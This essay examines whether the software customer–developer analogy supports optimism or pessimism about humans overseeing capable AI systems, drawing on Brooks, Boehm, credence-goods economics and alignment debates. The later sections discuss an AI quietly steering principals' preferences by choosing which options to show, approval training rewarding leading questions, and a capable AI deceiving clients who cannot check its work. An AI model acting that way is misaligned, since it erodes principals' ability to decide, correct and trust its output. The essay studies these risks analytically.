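# The programmer–customer analogy in arguments about AI oversight

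## The analogy and the argument built on it

The programmer–customer analogy compares people who direct AI systems with customers who commission software. Software developers have long complained that customers cannot say what they want until they see a working version. Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, apply this complaint to the principal, the person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. They ask whether a principal can oversee a more capable system, that is, direct, check and correct its work. Some conclude that oversight will fail, because customers' requests so often go wrong, while others conclude that it will work, because customers tend to get decent software in the end.

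A clinic of four doctors might commission a booking system to replace its paper diary. The developer interviews the practice manager and writes a ten-page plan. Patients will pick a doctor and a free fifteen-minute slot online, the system will send a reminder the day before, and the receptionists will see each day's list on a screen. The manager reads the plan, finds nothing wrong and signs. Three months later the developer delivers exactly what the plan describes, and within a week the receptionists want the diary back. Patients have filled every slot days ahead, so nobody who wakes up ill can see a doctor that morning. A man who needs an interpreter gets fifteen minutes, where the receptionists would have given him thirty. Nobody had misled the developer, but the receptionists had kept a few slots free each morning for years without thinking of it as a rule, and the manager, who does not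 work at the desk, did not notice that the plan left this out.

The ten pages are a specification, meaning the requirements someone has stated, in writing or otherwise. A requirement is anything the finished product must do or be to serve the customer well, whether or not anyone has stated it. The free morning slots were a requirement from the first day, though they were never in the specification.

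### Brooks on the client who does not know

Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, gave the complaint its best-known form. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987) argues that no single invention would bring a tenfold gain in software productivity within a decade. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into accidents and essence. Accidents are the difficulties of expressing a program in some language and running it on some machine, and better tools had already removed many of them. The essence is the design of the concepts themselves: what data there is, how the items relate, and what the program does with them. Brooks thought deciding precisely what to build was the hardest single part of the job and did the most damage when it went wrong.

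Brooks wrote that "the client does not know what he wants." In his view, clients usually don't know which questions need an answer, and have almost never thought the problem through in the detail a specification requires. Even a request to make the new system work like the old manual one is too simple, he wrote, because nobody ever wants exactly that. The clinic, for example, wanted patients to book online. Brooks also argued that a client, even with a software engineer's help, cannot specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

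Part of his explanation is that people find it hard to imagine from a description how software will behave. He also pointed out that software is hard to draw. An architect's client can look at a floor plan and notice that a room has no door. But software has no shape in space, and any attempt to draw its structure yields several overlapping diagrams, such as one for the flow of data and another for the order of events. The clinic manager had only a written description of the booking system, which could not show the waiting list empty at eight in the morning.

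Brooks relies on argument and long experience, and reports no measurements of how often specifications fail. The closest the essay comes to data is his account of what happened when students in his laboratory class changed their working method. He also allows exceptions, such as programs for sorting and some for solving differential equations, which let the user state the problem directly and get a solution. So "impossible" fits large products made to order for an institution with its own habits much better than it fits small or mathematical problems.

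In a side remark that is important for AI, Brooks answered some of his contemporaries who hoped to prove mathematically that programs were correct. He said that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification. The clinic's first version would have passed that test, yet it was still rejected, and any builder, human or machine, who followed the instructions flawlessly would have delivered the same system. Brooks doubted for a similar reason that the artificial intelligence of the 1980s would transform programming, because the hard thing is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it."

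### Planning everything first, or building in rounds

Brooks attacked purchasing habits based on the assumption that a customer can settle everything at the start. Under the waterfall approach, the developer writes down the requirements, gets approval, designs, codes, tests and delivers, finishing each stage before starting the next, so the customer first uses a working product at the end. The alternative is iteration, in which the developer builds a prototype, the customer tries it, and they revise the request or the product before the next round. A prototype is a partial working version that covers the main tasks and ignores the awkward cases. For the clinic, it might have been a bare screen showing one doctor's Monday appointments in the second week of the project. A receptionist would have asked where she keeps the urgent slots, and fixing the omission would have taken an afternoon.

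The programmer Dave Thomas recounts the history of the waterfall method in *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise* (2025). The method took its shape from the first diagram in an article by Winston Royce, which showed a staircase of stages. Its adopters paid little attention to the pages that followed, where Royce warned that late stages expose mistakes made many steps earlier. In 1995 the Standish Group, which surveyed the industry, reported that almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and within budget. Thomas blames people's inability to say accurately what they want. Cancelled projects have other causes too, but he makes his explanation more plausible by observing that the projects that succeeded often did so because teams quietly disobeyed the method, ignoring instructions that were plainly wrong and talking to one another. In 2001 a group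 of programmers published the Manifesto for Agile Software Development, which made small steps and constant feedback the official practice.

The difference between waterfall and agile shrinks when the rounds are very short. Thomas calls each agile step a miniature waterfall, running from requirements to tests in minutes. The blog post *waterfall in 15 minutes or your money back* (2025), which records one practitioner's impression, describes programmers with AI code generators drifting into "micro waterfall cycles", in which they write a careful specification and get the code almost at once. A series of waterfalls with a review of the result after each one is a form of iteration, and the two methods differ in how much the developer builds before the customer can object.

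### One analogy, opposite conclusions

Writers on AI have drawn contrary lessons from this history. The pessimistic reading is that principals are ignorant clients, so their requests will be wrong and a capable system will deliver the wrong thing. The alignment researcher John Wentworth takes this view in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), where he describes people who hand alignment research to an AI as clients who do not understand what they need. Thomas makes a milder argument about ordinary programming, that people ask an AI to meet a need as they perceive it, then run whatever comes back, often without understanding it. Much stronger tools have replaced the early-2025 coding tools he was writing about, but his complaint is about the person asking, and a stronger tool does not by itself improve the request.

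On the optimistic reading, principals can correct course once they see results, as customers do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". In the subtitle of his own post, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that it "increasingly looks solvable". His remark is about models, not customers, but it states the conclusion that optimists use the analogy to support. Here the AI company is the customer, and each successive model is a new round. Optimists have also argued from cases where all the rounds happen within a single job, such as when a clinic manager asks an AI for a booking system. One example is a 2020 online exchange over whether the waterfall method would still be bad if rebuilding cost nothing.

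Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the comparison to predict how people will spend their working time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they remark that people who have tried to outsource software or product development know how much of the effort goes into stating unambiguously what they want. They expect the same with AI, with human work shifting towards specification and oversight as systems take over more tasks. They also expect people to be constantly tempted to skip that work by letting AI systems carry out larger tasks from end to end, which would leave people with less insight into the process and less control over it.

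In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. AI shortens that third but not the work of understanding customers, writing specifications, testing, integrating and answering for the product. If a tool removes a share *a* of the effort, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A tenfold gain therefore requires a tool that removes nine tenths of the effort, the threshold Brooks (1986) named in the report version of *No Silver Bullet*. Removing one third makes the job 1.5 times as fast. The estimate is loose, and it assumes that AI doesn't help decide what to build. An AI that interviewed the receptionists and came back with the rule about morning slots would shorten that part too.

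Pessimists and optimists can both use the analogy because they draw on different parts of it. Brooks wrote that clients don't know what they want, and within a few paragraphs he proposed rapid prototyping as the remedy. A principal who cannot say what she wants is in this respect like every customer he described, including the satisfied ones. A pessimist who concludes from this that oversight will fail has to show that whatever helps customers is missing in the case of AI, and an optimist has to show that it is present.

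### The argument in numbered steps

Set out in full, the optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Customers cannot specify in advance what they want from a piece of software.
2. They still get usable software, because they recognise what suits them when they see it, share context with the developer, can try again cheaply, and deal with a developer who has reason to satisfy them.
3. Principals stand to capable AI systems as customers stand to developers.
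4. So iteration will serve principals too.

The first premise is Brooks's claim. The second is more important to the argument because it offers an explanation of why customers come out well, based on four conditions that one can look for elsewhere. All four hold for the clinic. The receptionists could tell within a week that the system did not suit them. Recognition is this ability to tell, on seeing a result, whether it is what one wanted. The developer already knew what an appointment is, and nobody had to write down that a doctor sees one patient at a time. Changing the slot rules took a few days, and the clinic still had its paper diary to fall back on. The developer also wanted the final payment and a recommendation to the clinic down the road.

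Some of the conditions can make up for others. A developer who knows little about clinics can compensate with extra rounds of revision if each round takes little time and money. If rounds take a lot of both, a developer who has worked for ten clinics may still get it right on the second attempt. The customer's ability to recognise a good result is harder to replace. If the receptionists had been unable to tell a good booking system from a bad one, they would have had no complaint to make, and the second version would have been better than the first only by luck or through the developer's own good judgement.

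Some of the software that the second premise counts as "usable" is usable partly because customers adapted to it. Brooks noticed that customers in the 1980s were happily buying off-the-shelf payroll packages of a kind that customers in the 1960s had refused, although neither the packages nor the needs had changed much. Computers, however, had become cheap. The buyer of a $2 million machine in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program, while the buyer of a $50,000 office machine could not afford one and changed the payroll procedure to fit the package. Such adaptation does little harm in a payroll office. But an argument that iteration will serve principals must show more than that they end up content, since they might be content only after giving up some of what they wanted.

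Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, and much of it depends on how large a gap in ability people expect between AI and humans. The post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) grants that iteration works where a human can read the record of what a system did and see whether anything is wrong with it, but denies that humans can do so reliably with a system smarter than they are. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no meaningful gap between AI and people who have AI to help them, so they find control much more tractable. Sharing their expectation is a reason to accept the third premise.

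### What makes an argument from analogy strong

An argument from analogy takes a known result in one case and infers the same result in a similar case. Its strength depends on whether the two cases share the features that produced the result. Other similarities lend no support, however many there are, and the absence of a single feature that the result depended on can make the inference fail. Likewise, the fact that the AI draws no salary and never visits the clinic weakens the analogy only if salaries or visits were part of why customers got usable software.

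Brooks's essay works through an example from the 1980s, when computer graphics had greatly improved chip design and enthusiasts for graphical programming argued that it would do the same for software design. Chips and software are both intricate, and engineers design both with the help of computers. Brooks nevertheless rejected the inference. Drawings help chip designers because a chip is a physical object, laid out in flat layers, and a drawing of it corresponds to the chip itself. Software has no such geometry, so it lacks the feature that made graphics useful in chip design.

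An analogy can also be sound for some purposes but not others. Brooks recalled being jolted in 1958 when he heard a friend speak of "building" a program, and he thought the metaphor had served programmers well by giving them the ideas of specifications and scaffolding. By 1987 he wanted to drop it, because builders work from a complete plan and he no longer believed that anyone could write one for software. He proposed that programmers speak instead of growing a system, starting from something that runs and adding to it piece by piece.

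AI systems most visibly resemble programmers in how they converse. A principal describes a task in ordinary language, and the system replies, perhaps asks a question, and returns a draft, much as the clinic's developer did. None of this is among the conditions in the second premise. A system could converse like an excellent developer even if its principal could not tell good work from bad, or had no second chance after a mistake. The same test applies to pessimists, because a story about a foolish client supports their conclusion only if the client failed for lack of something that principals also lack.

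The analogy may hold better for some tasks than for others. If a clinic asks an AI for a booking system, the receptionists who use it will know within a week whether it works, just as they would if a human programmer had written it. When an AI company asks an AI whether its next model is safe to release, it is much less clear who could check the answer in this way.

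## What it means that customers cannot say what they want

The optimistic argument starts from the premise that customers cannot specify in advance what they want. This could mean any of four things. A customer may want something definite but lack the words for it. She may never have thought about a case the software will have to handle. She may have no preference until she sees an option. Or she may have a clear preference that she would drop if she understood its consequences. Brooks's remark about the client who does not know what he wants covers all four. His remedy was to let the client try versions, which helps with some of these difficulties far more than with others.

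### Wants the customer cannot put into words

The clinic's wish to keep morning slots free is an example of this. If the developer had asked the receptionists for their booking rules, they would probably have described fifteen-minute appointments and the lunch break but not the slots they held back, because they had never had to explain those to anyone. Showing them a version of the software works better than asking, because they can compare it with what they are used to without having to describe either.

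The software engineer Barry Boehm thought that customers for new interactive software normally cannot say what they want. Boehm (2000), in *Spiral Development*, reports that users who are asked for the screen layout of a new decision-support system generally reply, "I can't tell you, but I'll know it when I see it." He concluded that developers should work out the requirements and the prototype together. *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, an article he published the same month, takes its first acronym from that reply and lists it among the developments that had unsettled the practice of fixing requirements before design. He was drawing on experience and gave no count of how often users answer this way. But he thought it risky *not* to write requirements down first when they are knowable, stable and free of unresolved risks.

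Boehm had earlier helped to measure the effect of showing people a prototype. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared seven student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, that had ten weeks to write the same program, an interactive tool for estimating the cost of a software project. Four teams presented a requirements document in week three and a design document in week six. The other three wrote neither document and demonstrated a prototype in week five. The course leaders commented on the documents and prototypes, and rated the finished programs. *Prototyping and Specifying* (Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage, 1995) reprints the averages, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

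| | Prototyping teams | Specifying teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per team | 325 | 584 |
| Lines of code | 2,064 | 3,391 |
| Ease of learning | 4.89 | 3.71 |
| Ease of use | 4.67 | 3.25 |
| Robustness | 3.89 | 5.13 |
| Functionality | 4.78 | 6.08 |

The four ratings add up to almost the same total for both methods, so the prototyping teams did about as well overall with 45 per cent less work. Team size and experience probably explain some of that difference. Kwan and Berry report in *Specify First or Build First?* that three of the four specifying teams had three members, while two of the three prototyping teams had only two. The specifying students averaged about 212 hours each and the prototyping students about 139, roughly a third less. The prototyping students also had more programming experience, 53 months on average against 36.

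Kwan and Berry suspect that the choice of program favoured prototyping, since most of the work lay in the user interface, which took up about 70 per cent of the code. The teams received the formulas for the cost estimates, which Boehm had published in 1981, so they mainly had to decide how the screens should look and behave. The people judging the screens knew the subject thoroughly. The experiment is decent evidence that teams can make software easier to use, with less effort, by showing people a version of it, but we can learn very little from it about customers who are unsure what the program should do.

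### Cases nobody has thought about

With the paper diary, a patient could book only when a receptionist was there to take the call. Online, at two in the morning, a patient can enter "chest pain" as the reason for booking and get a slot on Thursday. The practice manager has no view about this, even an unspoken one, because it has never come up. If the developer asks her, she will answer within seconds that the system should tell the patient to call an ambulance, because that follows from things she already wants.

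A prototype is less likely to help, because people trying out a demonstration don't enter symptoms like chest pain, and prototypes leave out exceptional cases anyway. This is consistent with the prototyping teams' low score for robustness, which meant protection against crashes and lost data.

Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace on what prompts people to ask questions. Two teams specified the same security gateway, a device that decides whether to send a message over a secure or an insecure line. One team used conventional methods, and the other also wrote its specification in a mathematical language, which leaves less room for unstated assumptions. The mathematical team asked the customer about 60 questions, of which roughly eight (14 per cent) concerned exceptional conditions. The conventional team asked about 40, of which roughly three (8 per cent) did. The mathematical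 specification took about 25 per cent more effort, and nobody published a follow-up on whether the questions prevented faults later. With only one team using each approach, the result is suggestive at best, but it is easy to believe that someone who has to write down what happens in every case will notice the cases she knows nothing about.

Asking customers what they want also has a drawback, because it takes little effort to add a wish to a document. When someone proposed a new feature in the 1984 experiment, the specifying teams tended to welcome it as one more sentence in the document, while the prototyping teams promised it only if there was time. This may be one reason the specifying teams wrote so much more code.

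The two remedies can be combined. In 1990 Mathiassen and colleagues had two student teams in Denmark write the same program using both documents and prototypes. The teams followed a method of Boehm's in which the largest remaining risk determines the next step. Their programs averaged 7.84 for robustness and 7.00 for ease of use, avoiding the weaknesses that the separate methods had shown. These teams had better tools and lighter course loads, they worked longer (743 hours on average), and the experimenters did the rating, so the higher scores do not prove that mixing is better. Mathiassen and colleagues emphasized the balance between the scores more than their level.

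### Wants that form when the customer sees an option

Suppose the developer has to decide whether patients pick a doctor or a time first. The clinic's four doctors have no opinion. When they see a version that starts with the doctor, they like it because patients will keep seeing someone who knows them. If they had seen a version that starts with the time, they would have liked that one because patients would wait less. Either way, the developer did not uncover something the doctors already wanted.

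The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 article, "The Construction of Preference", that people often construct a preference at the moment someone asks for it. *The Human at the Console*, a book chapter about satisfying goals that are in other people's heads, applies this idea to software. What people say they want depends on the wording of the question, the options in front of them, and whatever comparison comes to mind. So a developer who plans to identify the requirement before building assumes that a definite requirement already exists.

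The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein in the early 1970s. They offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. In both cases they were judging what the bets were worth to them, so if they had simply been reading off a stored preference, they should have favored the same bet both times.

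Developers would find it hard to distinguish this situation from the one Boehm described. Both kinds of customer say that they will know what they want when they see it, then look at a screen and say yes. To tell them apart, a developer would have to change the order of the versions or the alternatives on offer. A receptionist who needs urgent slots will ask for them whichever screen comes first, while the doctors' preference depends on what they saw. Few projects make this check, presumably because it means building more than one version. Offering alternatives side by side is also the best remedy available, because it lets the doctors consider both the familiar doctor and the shorter wait as they form a preference, though it cannot reveal one that did not exist.

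People who judge the output of AI systems also change their standards as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners experienced with language models use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a model's answers. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. Participants chose criteria for a good answer, marked individual answers with a thumbs up or down, and then saw how well the automatic checks agreed with their marks. As they marked more answers, they redefined some criteria and changed which ones were on the list, which the researchers called criteria drift. Several wanted to go back and change earlier marks.

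Two participants marked some answers before choosing any criteria, and both were glad they had. One said that while marking they had found rules that were not in the instructions to the model. Another participant, who had chosen criteria first, said the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples before starting. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date, but criteria drift comes from the people doing the marking, and better models would not obviously prevent it.

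This kind of drift could come from any of the difficulties described above. A participant who finds a missing rule may be putting into words something she already wanted, or she may be meeting a case for the first time. One who redefines a criterion may be making up her mind on the spot. The researchers did not test whether seeing the tweets in a different order would have led the same people to different criteria, so it is unclear how much of the change was discovery and how much was construction. Either way, a principal who writes down her standards before seeing any output should expect to revise them.

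### Wants that would not survive an explanation

The practice manager decides that patients should book only online, because phone calls take up half of the receptionists' morning. The developer builds this, and the manager likes the result because the phones are quiet and the appointment lists are full. Some of the clinic's oldest patients, who have never used the website, stop coming. The manager would not have wanted online-only booking if she had known this, but her screen shows only booked appointments, not the patients who gave up trying to make one.

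Seeing the result does little to help here, because the customer judges it by the same preference that caused the problem. In the other cases she corrects her request after seeing the screen, but here the screen matches the request, so seeing it reassures her that the request was right. She needs somebody to explain the consequence, for instance that a fifth of the patients over 75 have never logged in. The problem also differs from a hidden defect, such as a security hole, because she received exactly the system she asked for.

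Boehm describes a real case from the early 1980s in which a large government organisation commissioned an information system for more than a thousand users. The contract required a response time of under one second, based on user surveys and a simplified analysis. After two thousand pages of requirements, the designers found that they could meet this only with a highly customised arrangement of more than 25 minicomputers, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The customer and the developer then built a prototype, which showed that four seconds would satisfy users 90 per cent of the time. This cut the cost to $30 million.

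The prototype was useful only because the estimate came first. Users of a finished one-second system would have been delighted with it, and they could not have learned from using it that $70 million of its cost had bought speed they hardly needed. Once the designers had explained the price, the customer had a reason to use a prototype to find out whether a slower system would do.

Wentworth gives a more alarming example in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised, he shares the plans, and soon everyone has clean power. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have told him this if he had asked, but he never thought to ask, and testing the generator as a power source would not have raised the question. The AI is honest and competent, yet its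 user gets something he would have refused if he had understood it. A good human engineer would probably have told him unprompted, so part of the remedy is to build AI systems that do the same.

### Brooks against Wentworth

A claim in the same post by Wentworth contradicts Brooks. In most technical fields, Wentworth writes, people try designs, see what goes wrong and repeat until the design works. They can do this because "we usually have a pretty good idea of what we want". He thinks alignment is different because working out what we want is a central problem there, and trial and error is not enough to solve it. Brooks held that software clients almost never have a good idea of what they want, and that they get one by trying versions.

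Some of this disagreement is about what counts as having a good idea of what one wants. The receptionists could not have stated their requirement, but they knew within a week that the system did not meet it. Wentworth is right about software if that counts as knowing what they wanted, while Brooks is right if knowing means being able to write it down, though iteration still works in that case. Both can agree that when customers have not voiced a want or considered a case, a few rounds with an attentive developer will usually bring out the requirement.

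Iteration also seems to help in markets where nobody yet knows what people will want. Kwan and Berry summarise a study by MacCormack, Verganti and Iansiti of 29 products from 17 internet software companies in the 1990s. Products that got market feedback earlier were usually of higher quality, as rated by fourteen industry observers. Early feedback, effort spent on the overall design and the staff's experience of earlier projects together accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in quality. The companies reported their own figures after the fact, so the study cannot show that feedback caused the higher quality. But it is evidence against a strict version of Wentworth's claim, in which trial and error works only for people who already know their goal.

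The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber went further than Brooks in what they thought people could learn by trying. In 1973 they described "wicked" problems, mostly in social policy, which nobody can fully define in advance because people come to understand them by working on solutions. A clinic that wants to "fix the waiting" may learn by trying things whether it has too few doctors or too many missed appointments. The section *Requirements change* in a standard software engineering textbook applies the idea to large systems, whose requirements keep changing as the people involved revise their understanding of the problem. But Rittel and Webber did not think trial and error was safe, because attempts at a wicked problem have lasting effects on people's lives, and planners cannot build a motorway as a trial and then undo its effects.

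Wentworth's case is strongest for wants that customers would give up after an explanation. He supports it with a passage from another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, about a voter called Bob. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Someone cannot use this method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, meaning whether it would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano thinks the helper needs to understand what she is doing and why it should lead to a good outcome. She can still learn from data, but she also has to understand what the data mean for Bob's question.

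A persuader can find out Bob's vote, or his stated intention, within days and score every attempt against it. A helper has no such score, because Bob may be pleased with his decision on election day and still have chosen badly. In ten years he will see the society he got but not the one he would have had under the other candidate. Much of what helps Bob is more ordinary, such as reading two manifestos side by side to find priorities he couldn't articulate, or being asked about water policy when he has never thought about it. Trial and error can improve this part of the help, since Bob can say whether a summary or a question made things clearer. It can't settle whether Alice's policies would do what Bob hopes.

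Wentworth is therefore right that iteration is not enough to work out what we want, at least where the consequences are distant or invisible to the person choosing. He overstates the contrast with other fields, because software customers are often in Bob's position too, as the manager who lost her oldest patients was. Brooks was mostly writing about customers who could discover their mistake by using the product. An AI company can learn by trial which answers its users like, much as a persuader learns what moves Bob. To find out whether those answers leave users better off, it also needs some understanding of the consequences, which users' reactions do not provide.

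### Who chooses what the customer sees

If customers form some of their wants when they see an option, whoever picks the options partly decides what they will want. This need not involve dishonesty. The clinic's developer may show the doctor-first version because she has code left over from an earlier job, and a month later the doctors will sincerely say that continuity of care was always their priority. Human designers routinely have this influence. In Brooks's example, the businesses that rearranged their payroll procedures to fit a package let its makers settle questions that the businesses might have answered differently.

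In *Who Validates the Validators?*, six of the nine participants who used EvalGen began by asking GPT-4 to suggest criteria. The others used its suggestions after first marking some answers or writing a criterion of their own. Participants removed a few suggestions and typically added one or two. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised at how well the list reflected what they wanted. One of them had expected fewer than the seven criteria suggested, deleted some, and then decided that the rest covered everything. GPT-4's suggestions may have been good, or people who had just read a sensible list may have found it hard to think of anything else. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed participants to write out their full lists before seeing GPT-4's.

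Several things limit the influence of a human designer. Each version takes her time, so she can show only a few. She doesn't know in detail which arguments will persuade this manager. The manager can also ask the clinic down the road what it uses, and will probably hear about a different developer's ideas. An AI system can produce dozens of versions with little effort and show the manager three. It then makes much of the decision by choosing those three, and the manager never sees the rest. If the clinic down the road uses the same AI, its manager may have formed the same preference in the same way.

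The standard rule for choosing questions does not protect against this. *The Human at the Console* states the rule as choosing the question with the largest expected value of H(θ) − H(θ | *y*), where θ is what the user wants, *y* is her answer, and H measures uncertainty. The rule makes sense when the user has a want she hasn't stated, because asking about it doesn't change θ. But when she forms the want in response to the question, θ changes. Suppose the doctors are equally likely to end up favouring either design, so the uncertainty about their choice is one bit. A balanced comparison might make them three times as likely to choose doctor-first as the alternative, which still leaves 0.81 bits. A leading question that makes them certain to choose it leaves none. A system that scored its questions by how well it could predict the doctors' later answers would come to favour the leading question,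 even though that question reveals nothing about what they wanted beforehand. Training on people's approval may have a similar effect.

How much such steering could achieve depends partly on how persuasive the system is. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The AI systems were deliberately persuading people in both cases, so the results do not show that an AI asked for three designs will push one of them. An AI trying only to inform the doctors could use the same skill to explain the trade-offs unusually well. But customers used to be partly protected because a developer was seldom much better at arguing than they were, and they can no longer count on that.

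Offering alternatives is then a weaker remedy than it was with a human developer, because the AI both chooses and describes them. The doctors could restore some of its value by writing down what matters to them before they see any design, or by getting at least one option from a source the AI does not control. They could also ask for the best case for a version the AI left out, though the AI would still be making that case.

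## Whether the customer can judge the result

The users Boehm asked about screen layouts could not describe the one they wanted, but they expected to recognise it when they saw it. Their answer assumes that customers can recognise a good result, as does the second premise of the optimistic argument. The clinic's receptionists recognised within a week that a booking system was unsuitable, but they could use one for ten years without noticing that it let strangers read the patient records.

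### What a buyer can see, and when

Economists classify products by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection before paying, from experience goods, which she can judge only by using them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which the buyer may be unable to judge even after use, or could judge only at considerable expense.

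Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the difficulty to diagnosis, because the expert who sells the service also knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A driver whose car runs again can tell that the mechanic did enough. He can't tell whether the car needed the new engine he paid for or only a small adjustment and, unless he looks, he can't tell whether the engine was replaced at all. So the driver will reliably notice if the mechanic does too little (undertreatment), but not if he does too much (overtreatment) or charges for work he never did (overcharging).

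The clinic's booking system has properties of every type. The manager can judge the screen layout in a demonstration before she pays. Double bookings take longer to show up, because the fault may appear only when two patients click on the same slot at almost the same moment, but sooner or later two people will arrive for one appointment and the receptionists will know. A security hole may never show up. The clinic could go a year without trouble because the system was secure, because nobody had attacked it yet, or because someone had copied the records and kept quiet. The manager would see the same booking page whether the developer had undertreated the clinic by storing passwords carelessly, overtreated it by renting enough servers for a hundred clinics, or billed it for a security review that never took place.

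Ordinary software is therefore partly a credence good even when a human develops it, and Dulleck and colleagues list it among their main examples. Customers of credence goods do seem to buy services they don't need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may be healthier, but the gap is what we would expect if surgeons recommended some needless operations to people who couldn't tell. They also mention a survey for the US Department of Transportation which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The owners of those cars were presumably satisfied, so customer satisfaction is weaker evidence of good service than the second premise requires.

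A property's type depends on the buyer as well as the product. A patient with medical training may be able to check a diagnosis, and a security specialist could spend two days attacking the booking system before it goes live. The same is true of the work an AI does for a principal. A programmer can read a short script and a lawyer can spot a missing clause in a lease, but each would have to trust the AI on the other's document.

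### Whether checking is easier than producing

Wentworth's case against handing alignment research to an AI relies on the general claim that people who outsource thinking they could not do themselves get poor results by default. In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Jonathan Paulson objected that this proves far too much, since most office jobs consist of thinking somebody else outsourced. Paulson's explanation was that it is very often easier to be confident that work is correct than to do it.

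Wentworth replied that most successful outsourcing has a different explanation. Sometimes the buyer could have done the work, like the boss at a software company who used to be a programmer. Sometimes nobody needs the work to be right, because its real purpose is to impress people who can't judge it. And sometimes the product is standard, like a simple mortgage, and experts notice when other experts get it wrong even if the clients don't. He gave the example of medicine, where placebos easily fool patients but doctors have at least some idea of which treatments should work.

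Paulson answered that Tim Cook could not design an iPhone and the head of Boeing could not design an aeroplane. According to Wentworth, a leader only has to be able to do each individual piece of the work, down to the parts one can buy ready-made. He guessed that Steve Jobs had this ability and Cook does not, and that Boeing's planes are "wildly suboptimal" because its head lacks it. He offered no evidence for either guess, and in the second he concedes a good deal, because a suboptimal aeroplane still flies and a clinic would be content with a suboptimal booking system. Wentworth had already said that he expected mild failures to be more common than total ones, which is a much weaker claim than the one Paulson attacked.

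His point about standard products may matter more for AI than either of them suggested. A clinic that buys a popular booking package benefits from complaints made by the thousands of clinics that used it earlier. If the clinic's manager instead has an AI write a system in an afternoon, her clinic is its only user, so nobody else will find its faults. She still has some protection because the AI model is itself a standard product, and its users can learn about its typical mistakes from one another.

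Another commenter, Simon Fischer, thought almost all software development was a counterexample, since the client asks for a feature and then clicks around to see whether it works. Wentworth brought up his uncle, who works in the septic business and had hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers. The app was a mess. Fischer pointed out that you don't need to know how to code to see that an app is slow and buggy, and Wentworth agreed that his uncle had seen it. But recognizing a bad app wasn't enough to get his uncle a good one, because he couldn't tell which developers were competent and couldn't afford to pay one after another to build the whole app until a good one turned up.

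The commenter DirectedEvolution proposed three conditions under which a buyer can outsource work without having the relevant skill. A non-expert must be able to tell easily whether the whole project succeeded, some group of experts must be able to do it, and the buyer must be able to offer them a believable reward for success. The iPhone was hard to engineer, but anyone could see that it made calls and played music. John F. Kennedy could have promised $500 million to the first American organisation to land astronauts on the moon without knowing anything about rockets. But Louis XV of France could not have bought a smallpox vaccine with all his money, because nobody in his time had a standard way of testing whether a medicine worked.

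The vaccine example suggests that people can sometimes find a way to check a result they couldn't check before. Someone who is vaccinated and stays healthy cannot tell whether the vaccine was the reason, so for her it is a credence good. But researchers can measure the effect in a trial that compares thousands of vaccinated people with thousands of others. Similarly, an AI company can score a model on many problems whose answers the company knows, which gives it some idea of how far to trust the model on a problem whose answer the company doesn't know.

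DirectedEvolution conceded that alignment has no equivalent of looking at a drawing and asking for changes, because bad solutions can seem convincing. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* defines "conceptual" research by the methods available for evaluating it, rather than by the kind of thinking needed to produce it.

Fischer also said that Wentworth's general claim would prove that P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which means that checking is sometimes much easier than solving. For example, finding a staff rota that satisfies forty people's requests can take a very long time, but checking a finished rota against those requests is quick. Wentworth replied that complexity theory starts with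 a formally stated problem, so it leaves out whether the statement matches what anyone wants. He is right about the clinic's first booking system, which met its specification and still failed.

In a later review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment, defended checking on broader grounds. She argued that if understanding an idea were no easier than inventing it, the exchange of ideas would not work, and someone who had fully solved alignment would be no more likely to convince others than someone who had not. That seems correct for ideas in general, but a commenter called aysja noted that a capable system could exploit any part of a proposal that its readers don't understand or can't measure. Kosoy accepted that an AI expert might deceive its clients. She wanted strong safeguards against this but said nobody yet knew how to build them.

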